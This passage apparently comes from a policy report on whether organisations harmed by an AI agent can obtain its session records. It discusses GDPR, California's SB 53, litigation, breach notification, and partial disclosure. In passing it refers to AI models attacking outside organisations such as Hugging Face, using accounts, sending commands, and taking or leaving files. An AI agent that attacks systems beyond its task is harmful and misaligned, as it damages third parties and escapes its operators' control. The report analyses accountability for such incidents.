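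### The outsider without a right to the record

A company whose software used date-utils 2.3.2 has no contract with the firm that ran the build agent or with the platform that stored the session, and generally neither has to give it the event history. The GDPR gives individuals access to their own personal data, which may include a few lines of a transcript, but gives a company no equivalent right. Reports under SB 53 go to a state office, and California exempts them from its public-records law.

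A court could order disclosure in a lawsuit, and the police may be able to demand records in a criminal investigation. Both take time, and the outsider first has to work out whose agent it was. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded events and still didn't know which model had attacked it. An outsider that identifies the customer or provider should immediately ask them in writing to preserve the session, because routine deletion could remove the transcript within weeks.

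A right to request the record would also be useless to someone who doesn't know that anything happened. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached learned of the access from the laboratories. Requiring the record's holder to notify them would have helped them more than a right to request it. The data-breach rules mostly place the duty to notify on the organisation that lost control of its data, which can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

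Handing over a whole transcript may expose a working method of attack or another victim's credentials. Anthropic withheld most of its own transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked. A firm can instead give an affected outsider the part that concerns the outsider's systems, including the times, the accounts and network addresses the agent used, the commands it sent there, and any files it took or left. The firm should keep the complete record in case the outsider disputes the extract.
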